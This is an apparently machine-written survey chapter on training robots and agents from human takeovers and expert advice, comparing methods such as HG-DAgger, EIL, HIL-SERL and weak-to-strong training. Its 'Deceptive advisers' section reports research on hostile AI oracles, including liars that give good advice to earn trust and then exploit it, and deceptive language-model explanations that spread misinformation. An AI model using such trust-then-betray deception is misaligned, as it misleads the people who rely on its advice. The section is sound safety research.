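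The test task was to weave between parked cars on a two-lane road. Cloning, DAgger and HG-DAgger all started from the same 10,000 labels and received up to 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than the other two. DAgger became erratic in later rounds, when the learner had more control. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the driver gave worse labels as the car responded less to their steering.

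The HG-DAgger paper also reports results for policies trained on a real car with simulated obstacles. In a short test, HG-DAgger's policy had no collisions and never left the road. DAgger's policy had one collision and left the road once, and the behavioral cloning policy had one collision and left the road six times. These counts are too small to rank the methods.

The takeovers can also calibrate an automatic trigger. HG-DAgger records the ensemble disagreement at the start of each takeover and averages the last quarter of these values to get a threshold. In simulation, the trained policy had about 12 times as many collisions per metre when it started from a state above the threshold as when it started from one below it.

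### Learning from the steps the expert lets pass

HG-DAgger discards everything the learner did on its own. But an expert who watches without intervening is also judging that the learner is doing well enough. *Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) presents Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), a method that uses this judgment.

The learner gives each action a in state s a score Q(s, a) and takes the action with the lowest score. Here Q is a cost, so low values are good. Each step of a run puts a constraint on the scores, where B is a fixed threshold and a_E is the expert's action:

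| Part of the run | Constraint | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| The expert lets the learner continue | Q(s, a) ≤ B | max(0, Q(s, a) − B) |
| Last steps before a takeover | Q(s, a) > B | max(0, B − Q(s, a)) |
| The expert is in control | Q(s, a_E) < Q(s, a′) for every other action a′ | Σ max(0, Q(s, a_E) − Q(s, a′)) |

Training minimises the first two losses plus λ times the third. In an example with B = 0 and λ = 1, the arm moves towards the cup, an action with a score of 0.3, and the technician does nothing. The loss is 0.3, and training lowers the score. The arm then closes its gripper beside the cup, an action with a score of −0.5, and the technician takes over. The loss is 0.5, and training raises the score. The technician opens the gripper, an action the learner scores at 0.2, while its two alternatives score −0.1 and 0.6. The first alternative adds a loss of 0.3 because its score is lower,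 and therefore better, than that of the expert's choice. The second adds nothing.

During the ordinary parts of a run, the learner can act differently from the expert, as long as the expert tolerates it. Spencer and colleagues prove that the first two constraints in the loss are enough to teach the learner to stay in acceptable states, if its scores can represent the expert's judgments. Even a supervisor with only an emergency stop could therefore train it. HG-DAgger uses only the third constraint, which has no such guarantee, because a learner could copy every recovery perfectly and still keep getting into trouble.

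EIL was tested on a one-tenth-scale car that had to learn a sharp right turn by choosing among 64 short planned paths. The table shows how many steps each method needed before the car consistently avoided collisions, and how jerkily it steered after 24 rounds of 70 steps.

| Driver | Expert steps | All steps | Jerkiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | Over 1,680 | Over 1,680 | 0.0090 |
| HG-DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 |
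| EIL | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 |
| Human | – | – | 0.0114 |

EIL's 311 steps correspond to about a minute of expert control. HG-DAgger needed fewer steps, but its car wove from side to side because most of its training data came from sharp recoveries. EIL's advantage on the real car was therefore smoother driving. In simulation, where a program acted as the expert, EIL also learned from the fewest steps.

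Simulating the expert made it possible to vary how readily it took over. An intermediate threshold for stepping in worked best. An expert that stepped in at the slightest deviation had to steer more and kept the learner from making instructive mistakes, while one that hardly ever stepped in gave the learner too little to learn from.

### Combining takeovers with reward

A learner that also receives a reward can improve on the takeovers instead of copying their flaws. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) built such a system, HIL-SERL, in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*.

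An operator first spends about five minutes steering the robot to collect images of success and failure. A classifier trained on these images gives a reward when the task is complete. The operator records 20 to 30 demonstrations, and then the robot practises while the operator watches and takes over with a 3D mouse to correct it. Demonstrations and takeovers go into an expert store that supplies half of every training batch. The takeovers also go into a second store with the robot's own steps.

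The comparison method was HG-DAgger, with the same number of episodes and a similar number of takeovers. Some of the results, from 100 test runs per task:

| Task | Training hours | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip a cable into place | 1.25 | 95% | 100% |
| Insert a memory card | 1.5 | 29% | 100% |
| Fit a car dashboard with two arms | 2 | 41% | 100% |
| Pick up and insert a USB plug | 2.5 | 26% | 100% |
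| Mount a timing belt with two arms | 6 | 2% | 100% |

HIL-SERL reached 100% on all the other tasks too, mostly within 1 to 2.5 hours. It also completed tasks faster, in 5.4 seconds on average compared with 9.6 for the imitation methods, because discounting makes an early reward worth more than a late one.

Takeovers mattered most on tasks that need continual adjustment. With 200 demonstrations and no takeovers, success was 48% on the memory card task and zero on the dashboard task, but 100% on flipping an object in a pan, a quick movement that leaves little time for correction. For another fast task, whipping a block out of a Jenga tower, the operators made no live corrections and relied on 30 demonstrations.

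Luo, Xu and colleagues warn against repeatedly taking over for a long stretch and finishing the task. If the technician completes the whole job every time the arm misses the cup, a reward follows each miss, and the learner may come to assign a high value to missing. It works better to make short corrections and let the robot explore between them.

A reward classifier is not always practical. *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (Peng, Liu and Zhou, 2025) trains robots in real time from human takeovers and demonstrations, without a reward or pretraining.

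### Newer systems and a reversed ranking

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReF-HIL*, tested their own method alongside HIL-SERL and HG-DAgger on five tasks with a real robot arm. All methods started from the same 20 demonstrations. Success rates over 60 test runs per task were:

| Task | HIL-SERL | HG-DAgger | ReF-HIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push a T-shaped block into place | 16.7% | 86.7% | 100% |
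| Unscrew a bottle cap | 1.7% | 76.7% | 100% |
| Fit a gear | 6.7% | 38.3% | 95% |
| Pick up and insert a plug | 0% | 5% | 91.7% |
| Route two cables | 0% | 5% | 95% |

In the ReF-HIL study, HG-DAgger beat HIL-SERL on every task, reversing the earlier result. Training time may partly explain this. ReF-HIL reached 90% success after 18 to 63 minutes of practice, whereas HIL-SERL needed at least an hour on every task in its own tests, so a short comparison would disadvantage HIL-SERL. The robot, tasks and operators also differed. In both studies, the team that ran the comparison had developed the new method, so it makes sense for a builder to try HG-DAgger, the simplest of the three, before turning to reinforcement learning.

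ReF-HIL makes fuller use of each takeover. It learns a separate estimate of the reward from doing the task the human way, and penalises the learner for valuing human-like actions below that estimate. It also ranks the learner's last few actions before a takeover below the human-like action. Finally, it lets the learner follow its value estimates freely among actions close to what people have done, and training pulls the learner back if it leaves that region.

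This freedom mattered in the cable task. When Luo, Wang and colleagues penalized departures from the human-like action even inside the region, the success rate after about 70 minutes was 45% instead of 90%, though they ran each version only once. Removing the region lowered the success rate on the cable task by 18.3 percentage points but raised it on the gear task from 95% to 100%.

Other recent systems avoid copying takeovers directly. *ROVE* (2026) uses them to learn which actions are valuable, because humanoid robots are so awkward to steer that takeovers are often hesitant or wrong. *BEE* (2026) estimates how consistent people's corrections are along each dimension of movement and constrains the learner more tightly where the corrections agree. For example, people might always correct a gripper's height in the same way but turn it by varying amounts. BEE averaged 91.2% success, compared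 with 57.5% and 42.1% for two other methods.

### What watching costs

Counts of expert steps leave out the time the expert spends watching. In the model-car experiment, the person steered for 311 of 1,120 steps, so they watched for 2.6 minutes for every minute they steered. HIL-SERL's operators had to be available throughout training, even though the share of steps they controlled fell towards zero.

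The cup-handling arm fails in 40% of its attempts, and each attempt lasts 40 seconds. A technician who watches for ten minutes sees 15 attempts and takes over about six times. If the arm alerted the technician only when it was about to fail, the technician could handle 60 takeovers in the same ten minutes, at ten seconds each. Once the arm succeeds 95% of the time, a watching technician waits more than 13 minutes on average for each takeover, while responding to an alert still takes ten seconds.

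The calculation overstates the advantage of calls because it assumes a signal that catches every failure and never raises a false alarm. It also leaves out the roughly 100 minutes of practice the arm would need to produce 60 failures. But it shows why watching is a reasonable use of the human's time early in training and a poor one later.

*UniIntervene* (2026) trains a model to detect unproductive exploration and steer the robot back, so that a person has to do less of this. Compared with earlier systems, people took over 57% less often and the average success rate rose by 8.6%. But if someone still has to watch for problems the model misses, fewer takeovers save that person little attention. Gao and colleagues add that withholding help the robot needs can harm safety or leave the task unfinished.

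People also react late. If the technician takes a second to notice a bad grasp, an arm moving at five steps a second takes five more steps, and a method that treats every step before a takeover as approved will learn that those steps were fine. EIL marked the last 15 steps before each takeover as bad, and ReF-HIL uses up to ten, about one second of movement. Marking too many steps penalises good actions as well. Kelly and colleagues consider HG-DAgger unsuitable wherever a person can't recognise danger and react quickly.

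Inconsistent timing is harder to correct. *Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) used a simulated racing game in which the program acting as expert often gave very different scores to similar-looking states, so it tolerated some bad states and took over in some good ones. EIL and HG-DAgger improved quickly at first, then levelled off.

### Sharing the decision in Pac-Man

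The learner and the expert can also share the decision. *Interactive Teaching Strategies for Agent Training* (Amir, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) compared three arrangements in Pac-Man, with a fully trained program as the teacher and a fixed budget of advice. Its measure of a state's importance, like Torrey and Taylor's, was the gap between the highest and lowest reward estimates.

- **Teacher-started:** the teacher watches every state and corrects the learner when the gap in its own estimates exceeds 200 points and the learner is about to choose a different move.
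- **Learner-started:** the learner asks when a state seems important, uncertain or unfamiliar, and the teacher answers.
- **Joint:** the learner calls for attention when the gap in its own, less reliable estimates exceeds 50. The teacher then applies its stricter rule, and once it has given advice it keeps watching until the learner no longer needs help.

| Who starts | States the teacher had to look at | Episodes until the advice ran out | Learning |
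|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 72,382 | 90 | 3,056 points after 200 episodes |
| Learner | At most 6,359 | Under 40 | At most 2,688 points after 200 episodes |
| Joint | 64,711 | 140 | Slightly better than teacher-started |

The teacher chose better moments than the learner but had to look at more than eleven times as many states. The joint scheme kept the quality of the teacher's choices and reduced the number of states by a modest 11%, but the teaching lasted longer. Whether that is an improvement depends on the expert's situation. Checking fewer states helps a driver who is in the car anyway, but an expert who has come to the laboratory for the day would rather finish early.

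The joint scheme does better with a more experienced learner. When the learner had practised alone for 300 episodes instead of 100, the scheme saved more of the teacher's attention and took only 10 episodes longer than teacher-started advice. Having the learner call the teacher in uncertain or unfamiliar states worked worse than having it call at random 50% of the time, because mistakes in those states were seldom serious. Amir and colleagues expect such calls to work better than random ones in tasks such as mapping new terrain, where the robot can reverse almost any move and few states carry a risk of serious mistakes.

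### Does expertise help in judging a handover?

Deciding who should act requires judging the learner as well as the task. Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025), in *Modeling the Centaur*, separated these two judgments in chess. Their team consisted of Maia, a program trained to play like a human, and Leela, which learned only by playing against itself. When the two disagreed, a selector decided whose move to play. The expert selector was Stockfish, a very strong chess engine, and no people took part.

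The team played 1,000 games against a weaker setting of Stockfish. The score is the average result per game, with a win worth 1 and a draw worth ½.

| Who chooses between the moves | Score |
|---|---|
| Nobody (Maia plays alone) | 0.400 |
| Stockfish, at its best setting | 0.501 |
| A trained selector | 0.544 |
| A program that can simulate both players and the opponent | 0.799 |

Stockfish achieved about a quarter of the gain that the simulating program showed was possible, and the trained selector achieved about 36%. Making Stockfish search much deeper hardly helped, although at the deepest setting it would have scored 0.942 if it had played the games itself. Stockfish evaluates a move as if an equally strong player will make all the later moves, so it may rate highly a sharp attack that would lose when Maia continued it.

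The trained selector saw only the position, not the two suggested moves. During its training, the system played out both moves at each disagreement and recorded the results, so the selector learned which player tended to do better in which kind of position. It had an advantage only when the players were nearly equal in strength. With a somewhat stronger Leela, Stockfish was the better selector, and with a much stronger one, neither selector improved on Leela alone. The weaker player then had only a few important contributions, and these were hard to find.

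This was a study of team play, and neither Maia nor Leela learned from the handovers, but it points to a risk in training. A technician may return control as soon as the gripper is in a position that the technician finds easy, even if the learner has never succeeded from there. Recording how often the learner succeeds after each handover would show whether this is happening.

### Choosing an arrangement

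Human-started takeovers suit the early hours of training, when the learner's own signals are poor and failures are frequent. They also suit robots that someone has to supervise anyway, such as a car with a safety driver, as long as mistakes develop slowly enough to correct. When mistakes develop too fast for that, recorded demonstrations are a better use of the expert's time.

Letting the learner start requests works well when the expert has other work to do and the learner fails only occasionally. The joint scheme needs an expert who can respond at short notice and a learner whose value estimates are accurate enough to distinguish dangerous states from harmless ones.

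A builder can start training with a technician who decides when to step in, and later let the system request help instead. While the technician is still watching, the system can record an uncertainty signal at every step without acting on it. The builder can then compare the log with the technician's takeovers to see how many the signal would have triggered and how often it would have requested help unnecessarily. If the signal would have missed one takeover in three, the technician should keep watching.

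## When the expert is wrong, biased or too far ahead

The learner needs a rule for how far to rely on the expert's answers, no matter who decides when the expert steps in. Much of the theory assumes an expert who is never wrong. In practice, the expert's answers can mislead in several ways, and a remedy for one kind of error can be useless against another.

### Kinds of misleading answer

| Source of the problem | Example with the cup | What happens to a learner that copies |
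|---|---|---|
| Random error | The technician means "right" but presses "left" | It needs more labels, but can end up more accurate than the technician |
| Systematic bias | The technician always grips tall cups too high | It learns the same mistake and becomes confident in it |
| Mediocre skill | The technician's route works but is slow | It stops improving at the technician's level |
| Hidden knowledge | The technician knows which cups are full, and the camera doesn't show it | It gets conflicting labels for identical images |
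| Deception | An adviser gives good advice until a bad grasp would break the cup | It fails where failure costs most |

Suppose the arm must move left or right, and the expert is right 70% of the time. If the errors are random and independent, the learner can ask the same question several times and take the majority answer. With five answers, the chance that at least three are right is

10 · 0.7³ · 0.3² + 5 · 0.7⁴ · 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.84.

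A biased expert with the same accuracy is always wrong in the same 30% of states, so repeating the question changes nothing.

| Times asked | 1 | 3 | 5 | 11 | 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random error | 70% | 78% | 84% | 92% | 97% |
| Bias | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

A learner seldom needs to query the same state twice. If it has labels from many similar states, training works like a vote among them, and the most probable action is usually the right one. But when the expert is biased, the wrong labels agree with each other, so the learner's uncertainty falls and it stops querying the expert in the states where the expert has misled it.

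Only evidence from another source, such as a second expert or a reward, can expose an expert's bias. Reward also helps when the expert's skill is mediocre, and Chen and colleagues' learners used it to surpass their partly trained experts.

### Five ways to use an imperfect controller

Industrial machines often come with a controller that works fairly well. A common type, the PID controller, sets its action from the current error, the sum of past errors and the error's rate of change. *When (and How) to Trust the Expert* (Berthelot, Preux and Akrour, May 2026) compares five methods that query such a controller while a learner trains. The methods can query the controller at every step without penalty, so the comparison tests how well they use its answers, not how few they request.

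All five methods build on soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. It trains a policy together with a *critic*, a network that estimates the value of each action.

- IBRL takes the controller's action or the learner's, whichever has the higher estimated value.
- JSRL-curriculum lets the controller start each episode and hands over to the learner earlier and earlier as training goes on.
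- JSRL-training-time lets the controller act during the first part of training, then leaves the learner on its own.
- Residual SAC adds a limited correction to the controller's action.
- EDGE, the team's own method, picks one of the two actions at random, with odds that depend on a cautious estimate of their values.

EDGE trains several critics to estimate the value of an action. Its cautious estimate is the lowest of their values minus κ times the gap between the highest and lowest. The controller acts with probability 1/(1 + exp(−D/τ)), where D is the cautious estimate for the controller's action minus the one for the learner's. The builder tunes κ and τ. Suppose two critics value the controller's action at 10 and 12 and the learner's at 9 and 15. With κ = 1, the cautious estimates are 8 and 3, so D = 5. With τ = 5, the controller acts 73% of the time, although the learner's action has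 the higher average value.

Each method got the same number of tuning trials and a million training steps. Berthelot and colleagues trained each method with 100 random seeds on three tasks and 50 on the fourth. The scores are averages over the middle half of the runs. In the aircraft task, a plane has to follow a circular path, and a crash ends the episode.

| Task | SAC, no expert | IBRL | JSRL-curriculum | JSRL-training-time | Residual SAC | EDGE |
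|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | −6,099 | 9,536 | 9,291 | 9,651 | 3,211 | 9,409 |
| Four tanks | 243.1 | 239.4 | 239.0 | 237.2 | 250.4 | 242.7 |
| Glass furnace | 5,406 | 5,413 | 5,405 | 5,409 | 5,424 | 5,416 |
| Running cheetah | 666.9 | 813.5 | 817.5 | 773.5 | 738.8 | 751.2 |

The controller greatly improved results on the aircraft task and helped on the cheetah task. It made little difference on the tanks and furnace tasks, and most methods did slightly worse with it on the tanks.

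Berthelot and colleagues attribute the differences to three failure modes. One is a *blind spot* that IBRL can develop. IBRL doesn't try the learner's own action where the controller's looks better, so the critic's estimate of the learner's action goes out of date, but the learner keeps adjusting its policy to that estimate. On the tanks, where the controller was nearly as good as trained SAC, IBRL finished 1.5% below SAC. The blind spot can't be the whole explanation, because both versions of JSRL lack it and scored lower than IBRL.

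Residual SAC can correct the controller only up to a fixed maximum size, and a poor controller may need a larger correction. This problem, called *saturation*, is why Residual SAC scored only 3,211 on the aircraft. The limit helps when the controller is good, because the learner starts at the controller's level and cannot move far from it.

JSRL-training-time is vulnerable to a *poisoned start*, in which a badly tuned controller fills the learner's memory with bad experience and is then removed. This showed up in the degradation tests, which used 50 seeds and three kinds of damage: a mistuned controller during training, a constant offset added to the controller's actions after training, and noise in the learner's observations after training. With a badly mistuned controller on the aircraft task, JSRL-training-time fell from the best score in the table to −6,590, worse than having no expert.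 EDGE fell less, to −4,745. Under offset and noise on the same task, only Residual SAC kept a positive score.

Under the resulting rule, the choice of method depends on the controller's score as a fraction of SAC's, whether failure can end an episode, and the kind of damage the builder expects.

| Situation | Use | Avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Controller above about 90% of SAC, failure does not end the episode | Residual SAC | IBRL |
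| Controller below about 60% of SAC, failure does not end the episode | IBRL or JSRL-curriculum | Residual SAC |
| Failure can end the episode | JSRL-curriculum or EDGE | Residual SAC |
| Controller may be badly tuned during training | JSRL-curriculum or EDGE | JSRL-training-time |
| Offset or noise after training | Residual SAC | – |

A builder can estimate SAC's score from a pilot run about a tenth of the full length, and should treat a controller of unknown quality as weak. The rule is based on failure modes identified after seeing results on just four tasks, so it is a hypothesis to test elsewhere. It is also cautious, recommending neither JSRL-training-time nor IBRL, although they scored highest on the undamaged aircraft task.

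For the tanks and the furnace, Berthelot and colleagues advise using the controller unchanged because, they say, no method beat it. This is hard to reconcile with their own figures, in which the two controllers reach 98% and 80% of SAC's score, so SAC alone would already be ahead.

A PID controller's actions depend on past errors, so it may act differently in two states that look the same to the learner. The study therefore gave all five methods the controller's internal memory as an extra input. In a shorter test on the aircraft task, removing that input lowered EDGE's score by about 70%. If the expert is a program, passing its internal state to the learner is an easy improvement.

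### When asking lowers success

An expert can be right about its own part of a task and still give harmful advice. In *Shared Control with Black Box Agents using Oracle Queries*, Avraham and Mirsky (2024) studied a learner that controls one half of a system and can't see the state of the other. A step succeeds when the two halves agree on an action. In a test called "Strategy", the learner has to fail one step before it can succeed at the later ones.

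The learner could consult one of two oracles. A *planning oracle* had information about the whole system and gave the best long-run action. A *short-sighted oracle* had information about only the hidden half and predicted that half's next move. The table gives the average share of failed steps.

| When the learner asks | Planning oracle | Short-sighted oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 47% | 49% |
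| Always, in training only | 53% | 55% |
| Always, in training and use | 1% | 99% |
| When asking has the higher expected reward, in training and use | 8% | 56% |

Always following the short-sighted oracle doubled the failure rate. Nearly all of this harm, and of the planning oracle's benefit, came from following advice during use rather than in training. In another test, where the learner had to find one correct sequence, advice in training mattered much more. Asking the planning oracle at every training step cut failures from 98% to 0.2%, while asking the short-sighted oracle cut them only to 87%.

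Avraham and Mirsky then let the learner decide when to ask. Under one rule, it asked when an answer should reduce its entropy. Under another, it asked when it gave its own action a probability of 0.95 or less. In "Strategy", both rules avoided the harm from the short-sighted oracle, but their failure rates of 49% to 51% were no better than those from choosing actions at random. The rules did no better with the planning oracle. Both rely on the learner's confidence, which shows whether it needs help but not whether this oracle can give it.

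The rule in the table's last row learns from reward whether asking leads to success. It was the only one that made good use of the planning oracle, although its results varied widely between runs. In the sequence test, a learner with the planning oracle often needed few questions after a short time, while one with the short-sighted oracle kept asking. A query rate that does not fall may therefore mean that the oracle's answers are poor.

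### Learners that surpass their teachers

Random errors can cancel across many teachers, as well as across many answers from one teacher. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained networks to predict the next character in records of online chess games, each using only games by players up to a certain rating. The networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. A network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players.

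The effect depends on the *temperature*, a setting that controls how a network picks a move from its predicted probabilities. At temperature 1 it draws a move in proportion to them, and near 0 it almost always takes the most likely one. Suppose 40% of players find the good move in some position, and the other 60% split evenly among six different blunders. A network that imitates them perfectly plays the good move 40% of the time at temperature 1. Near 0 it plays the good move almost every time, because each blunder has a probability of only 10%. If the other 60% all made the same blunder, the network would play that blunder almost every time near 0.

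Zhang and colleagues proved that an imitator at temperature 1 cannot beat the best of its teachers, assuming each teacher labels the same kinds of state equally often. At low temperature it can, even with a single teacher, if that teacher's errors are random. Lowering the temperature raised the chess network's estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points per position on average, with much larger gains in a few positions. The 1500 network probably had less to gain because stronger players vary less in their moves. Zhang and colleagues did find less variety in stronger players' games, though they could measure it only in common positions.

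In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, some of the same researchers asked what happens when teachers have the same misconceptions (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). They trained a small language model on texts about fictional people and places, written by simulated experts with partly false beliefs. When the experts' errors were independent, a model trained on 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts got more than 80% right.

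With shared errors, voting fails. A learner can still surpass every teacher if each writes mostly about what they know, because correct statements then outnumber false ones on every subject. For two experts a and b, a necessary condition is that

average of [r(a, x) − r(b, x)] · [g(a, x) − g(b, x)] > 0,

where r(a, x) is the quality of a's answer on input x and g(a, x) is a's share of the training examples for that input. In other words, the better expert on a subject has to supply more of the data about it. A builder who chooses whom to ask can create this condition deliberately. The taxonomy also includes learners that combine facts no single teacher knew together, such as where a person works and which country that workplace is in.

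A learner may also surpass its teacher because it already knows more. OpenAI tested this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), by training large language models on the answers of smaller ones. The measure was the *performance gap recovered*:

(student − teacher) / (student trained on correct answers − teacher).

If a weak teacher scores 40%, a student trained on its labels scores 60%, and a student trained on correct answers scores 80%, the first student has recovered half of the 40-point gap. On 22 language tasks, large students often recovered more than half. They had already learned much from earlier training, and the teacher's labels mainly showed them which task to perform.

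Chess puzzles were harder in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. With the smallest teachers, students recovered almost none of the gap, and larger students recovered less than smaller ones. Passing the labels through models of intermediate size helped. Students also copied some of their teachers' errors, and when a student was much larger than its teacher, its accuracy could start to fall before it had gone through the training data once. For the smallest teacher and largest student, a change to the loss that let the student keep confident predictions that differed from its teacher's labels raised the median share of the gap recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

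More recent work tries to identify a weak teacher's good labels. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) uses questions with known answers to train a small extra network, which learns to estimate from the teacher's internal activity the probability that the teacher's answer is correct. The student then trains only on the labels with the highest estimates. The table shows the share of chess puzzles solved by the largest student in each of two families of language models. Each student trained on the same number of puzzles.

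| Family | Teacher | Student, random labels from the teacher | Student, trusted labels | Student, correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 6.9% | 38.1% | 44.1% | 39.9% |
| OLMo2 | 28.5% | 38.3% | 41.5% | 54.5% |

With Qwen3, students learned more from a very weak teacher's selected labels than from correct ones. Most of this lead came from the choice of puzzles. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept the trusted puzzles but replaced the teacher's moves with the official solutions, the student solved 43.6%. A random selection with the same mix of difficulty gave only 35.9%, so easier puzzles do not explain the result, at least for the largest student. Using each student as the next one's teacher, from the smallest model to the largest, raised the result to 48.2%. A large gap remained with OLMo2, so selection does not always make up for weak labels. The extra network also works poorly when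 the format of the task changes, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess.

### A best move the learner cannot follow up

Advice can fail when a weaker player has to make the later moves, a problem that also limited Stockfish as a selector for Maia and Leela. For example, a chess engine might recommend a sacrifice that wins with perfect play, but a weak player might find the follow-up in only 30% of games and lose the rest. A quieter move that gives the same player an expected score of 0.55 rather than 0.3 would be better advice.

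*Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues, 2026) expresses this with a value estimate Q_H(s, a), the expected result if the player takes action a and then continues alone. If only one intervention is possible, the best advice in a given state is the action with the highest Q_H. Its benefit is Q_H(s, a) − V_H(s), where V_H(s) is the expected result without advice.

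The team estimated these values with a network trained on 256 million positions from human games, then simulated a single intervention in each of 500,000 positions. Moves chosen to suit the player beat Stockfish's at every level, by more than two percentage points for players rated 800 and by about 0.3 for those rated 2400. The advantage disappeared when interventions were frequent, because the program could then follow up with more strong moves. Stockfish's moves became better once the program intervened on more than about half of the moves for players rated 800, or more than about 5% for players rated 2400.

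Twenty people then played 600 games from positions in which the network predicted a difference of at least 20 percentage points. Players rated below 2000 did significantly better after the moves chosen for them than after Stockfish's, but there was no difference for those rated above 2000. The study confirms that the effect exists in people, but because the positions were hand-picked, it gives little evidence of the effect's usual size.

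Strong moves still help weaker players when they come at the right moment. In *On the Effect of Cheating in Chess* (2026), one well-chosen engine move per game raised a player's average score against an equal opponent from 0.51 to 0.67, and four raised it to 0.91.

The choice is more complicated during training because the learner is also improving. A learner that only imitates should usually get the best action, since it may later learn the follow-up from other labels. A learner that judges advice by reward may try the sacrifice, lose, and conclude that the sacrifice was bad. The expert can prevent this by also playing the next few moves. Advice tailored to the learner's present weakness can keep the learner away from situations it needs to practice, as Narayanan and colleagues acknowledge.

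### Several experts at different prices

Some systems can call on more than one expert, so the learner must choose whom to ask as well as what to ask and when. The most accurate expert may be too expensive for routine questions. Experts may also differ in what they know, and some may be busy or refuse to answer.

Suppose two vision programs each answer a left-or-right question correctly 80% of the time and charge 2 cents per answer. The technician is right 95% of the time and charges 20 cents. The learner asks both programs and calls the technician only if they disagree. If all errors are independent, the programs are both right in 64% of cases, both wrong in 4%, and disagree in the other 32%. The average cost is 4 + 0.32 · 20 = 10.4 cents, about half the technician's price, and the accuracy is 0.64 + 0.32 · 0.95 = 94.4%, almost as high as the technician's.

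If the programs share a bias and always make the same mistakes, they never disagree, so the learner never calls the technician and accuracy stays at 80%. Two programs trained on the same data may well come close to this. Sending the technician a random sample of the answers the programs agree on would reveal the problem.

Such checks can also set a threshold for trusting a cheap expert. Suppose the technician checks n answers whose trust score is above some threshold and finds a share r of errors. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true share of errors above that threshold is at most

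r + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

If 5% of 200 checked answers are wrong and δ = 0.05, the limit is 13.7%. With 1,000 checked answers, it falls to 8.9%. Uzunoğlu and colleagues use this formula to pick the lowest threshold that keeps errors under a target. With a 10% target, they kept about 16% of the labels, and the actual error rate stayed below the target. Strictly, the guarantee holds only for a threshold fixed in advance, so trying many thresholds on the same checked answers weakens it.

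### Deceptive advisers

A deceptive adviser can choose when to be wrong, which makes any score based on its past accuracy unreliable. An adviser that is right in 95 out of 100 states seems trustworthy, but the other five may determine whether the agent succeeds.

In *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2020) proposed an experiment in which a chess player gets advice from an oracle far stronger than either player. The advice is meant either to help the player win or to make the player lose, and the player knows only the probability of each. The researchers hoped that such games would be practice for dealing with a future superintelligent AI that can only answer questions.

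One proposal is to train four programs: the player, a friendly oracle, a hostile oracle and an opponent that has no information about the oracles. The player would choose a move before seeing the advice and could then only keep that move or switch to a suggested one, so every switch would show the oracle's influence. The main result would be the probability of a friendly oracle below which the player learns to ignore all advice.

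Suppose the player wins 50% of games alone, 80% by always obeying a friendly oracle and 10% by always obeying a hostile one. Always obeying improves the player's chance of winning only if the oracle is more than 57% likely to be friendly. A player who can spot some of the bad moves could benefit from advice at a lower probability. A player in a nearly lost position should listen to almost anyone, and Miller and colleagues would exclude such cases because they don't test judgment.

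Even a friendly oracle's best move may look absurd to a weak player, and a hostile oracle can offer any argument that a friendly one can. Asking for reasons is therefore a doubtful safeguard. In a randomised trial described in MIT Media Lab's *Deceptive Reasoning by AI Can Amplify Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), deceptive explanations from a language model changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did.

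*Deception Chess* (Zane, 2023) reports a small experiment with people in which a weak player played a game against a chess program with advice from three stronger players, one honest and two lying. The player won, but afterwards put a 70% probability on one of the liars being the honest adviser.

At first, the liars mostly suggested good moves to gain trust, and the program collapsed before one of them could exploit that trust. The same liar also helped by accident when inventing a risk that the queen might get trapped, to discredit a queen move that the honest adviser supported. Later analysis showed that the risk was real. Near the end, the honest adviser recommended giving up a pawn to reach a winning endgame, but the player refused because it looked like a trick.

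In *Deception Chess*, the player judged each move on its merits instead of trying to work out who was lying. That is easier when the advisers are only moderately stronger than the player, as they were here. Zane organised just two games, so the method hasn't been tested against an adviser as strong as Stockfish.

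## Asking in order to avoid irreparable mistakes

In some tasks, a learner can make a mistake that it can't make up for by acting well afterwards. Hitting a pedestrian while driving is such a mistake, unlike losing a chess game by following bad advice, after which the player can start another. When a task contains irreparable mistakes, the learner needs an expert mainly to find out that an action is dangerous without trying it.

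### Why trial and error fails

A reinforcement learner discovers that an action is bad by taking it, or by taking a similar one. This works if the agent can recover, or if someone resets it after each episode. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies tasks where neither is true. The paper calls any irreparable harm a *catastrophe*, such as a serious medical error or the crash of a robotic vehicle. Such tasks have the worst possible recoverability, since one wrong action can eliminate all the reward the agent might still have received. An untried action could be excellent or disastrous, and a learner that can only experiment can't tell which without taking it.

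Adding up points is also a poor way to score these tasks. Let pₜ be the probability that the agent avoids catastrophe on step t, given that it has avoided one so far. The probability of getting through all T steps is the product

p₁ · p₂ · … · p_T.

An agent that is 99.9% safe on every step has only about a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of surviving 1,000 steps. To raise that chance to 99%, the agent would need to reduce its risk to about 1 in 100,000 per step.

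| Safety per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | Practically 0 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.999% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

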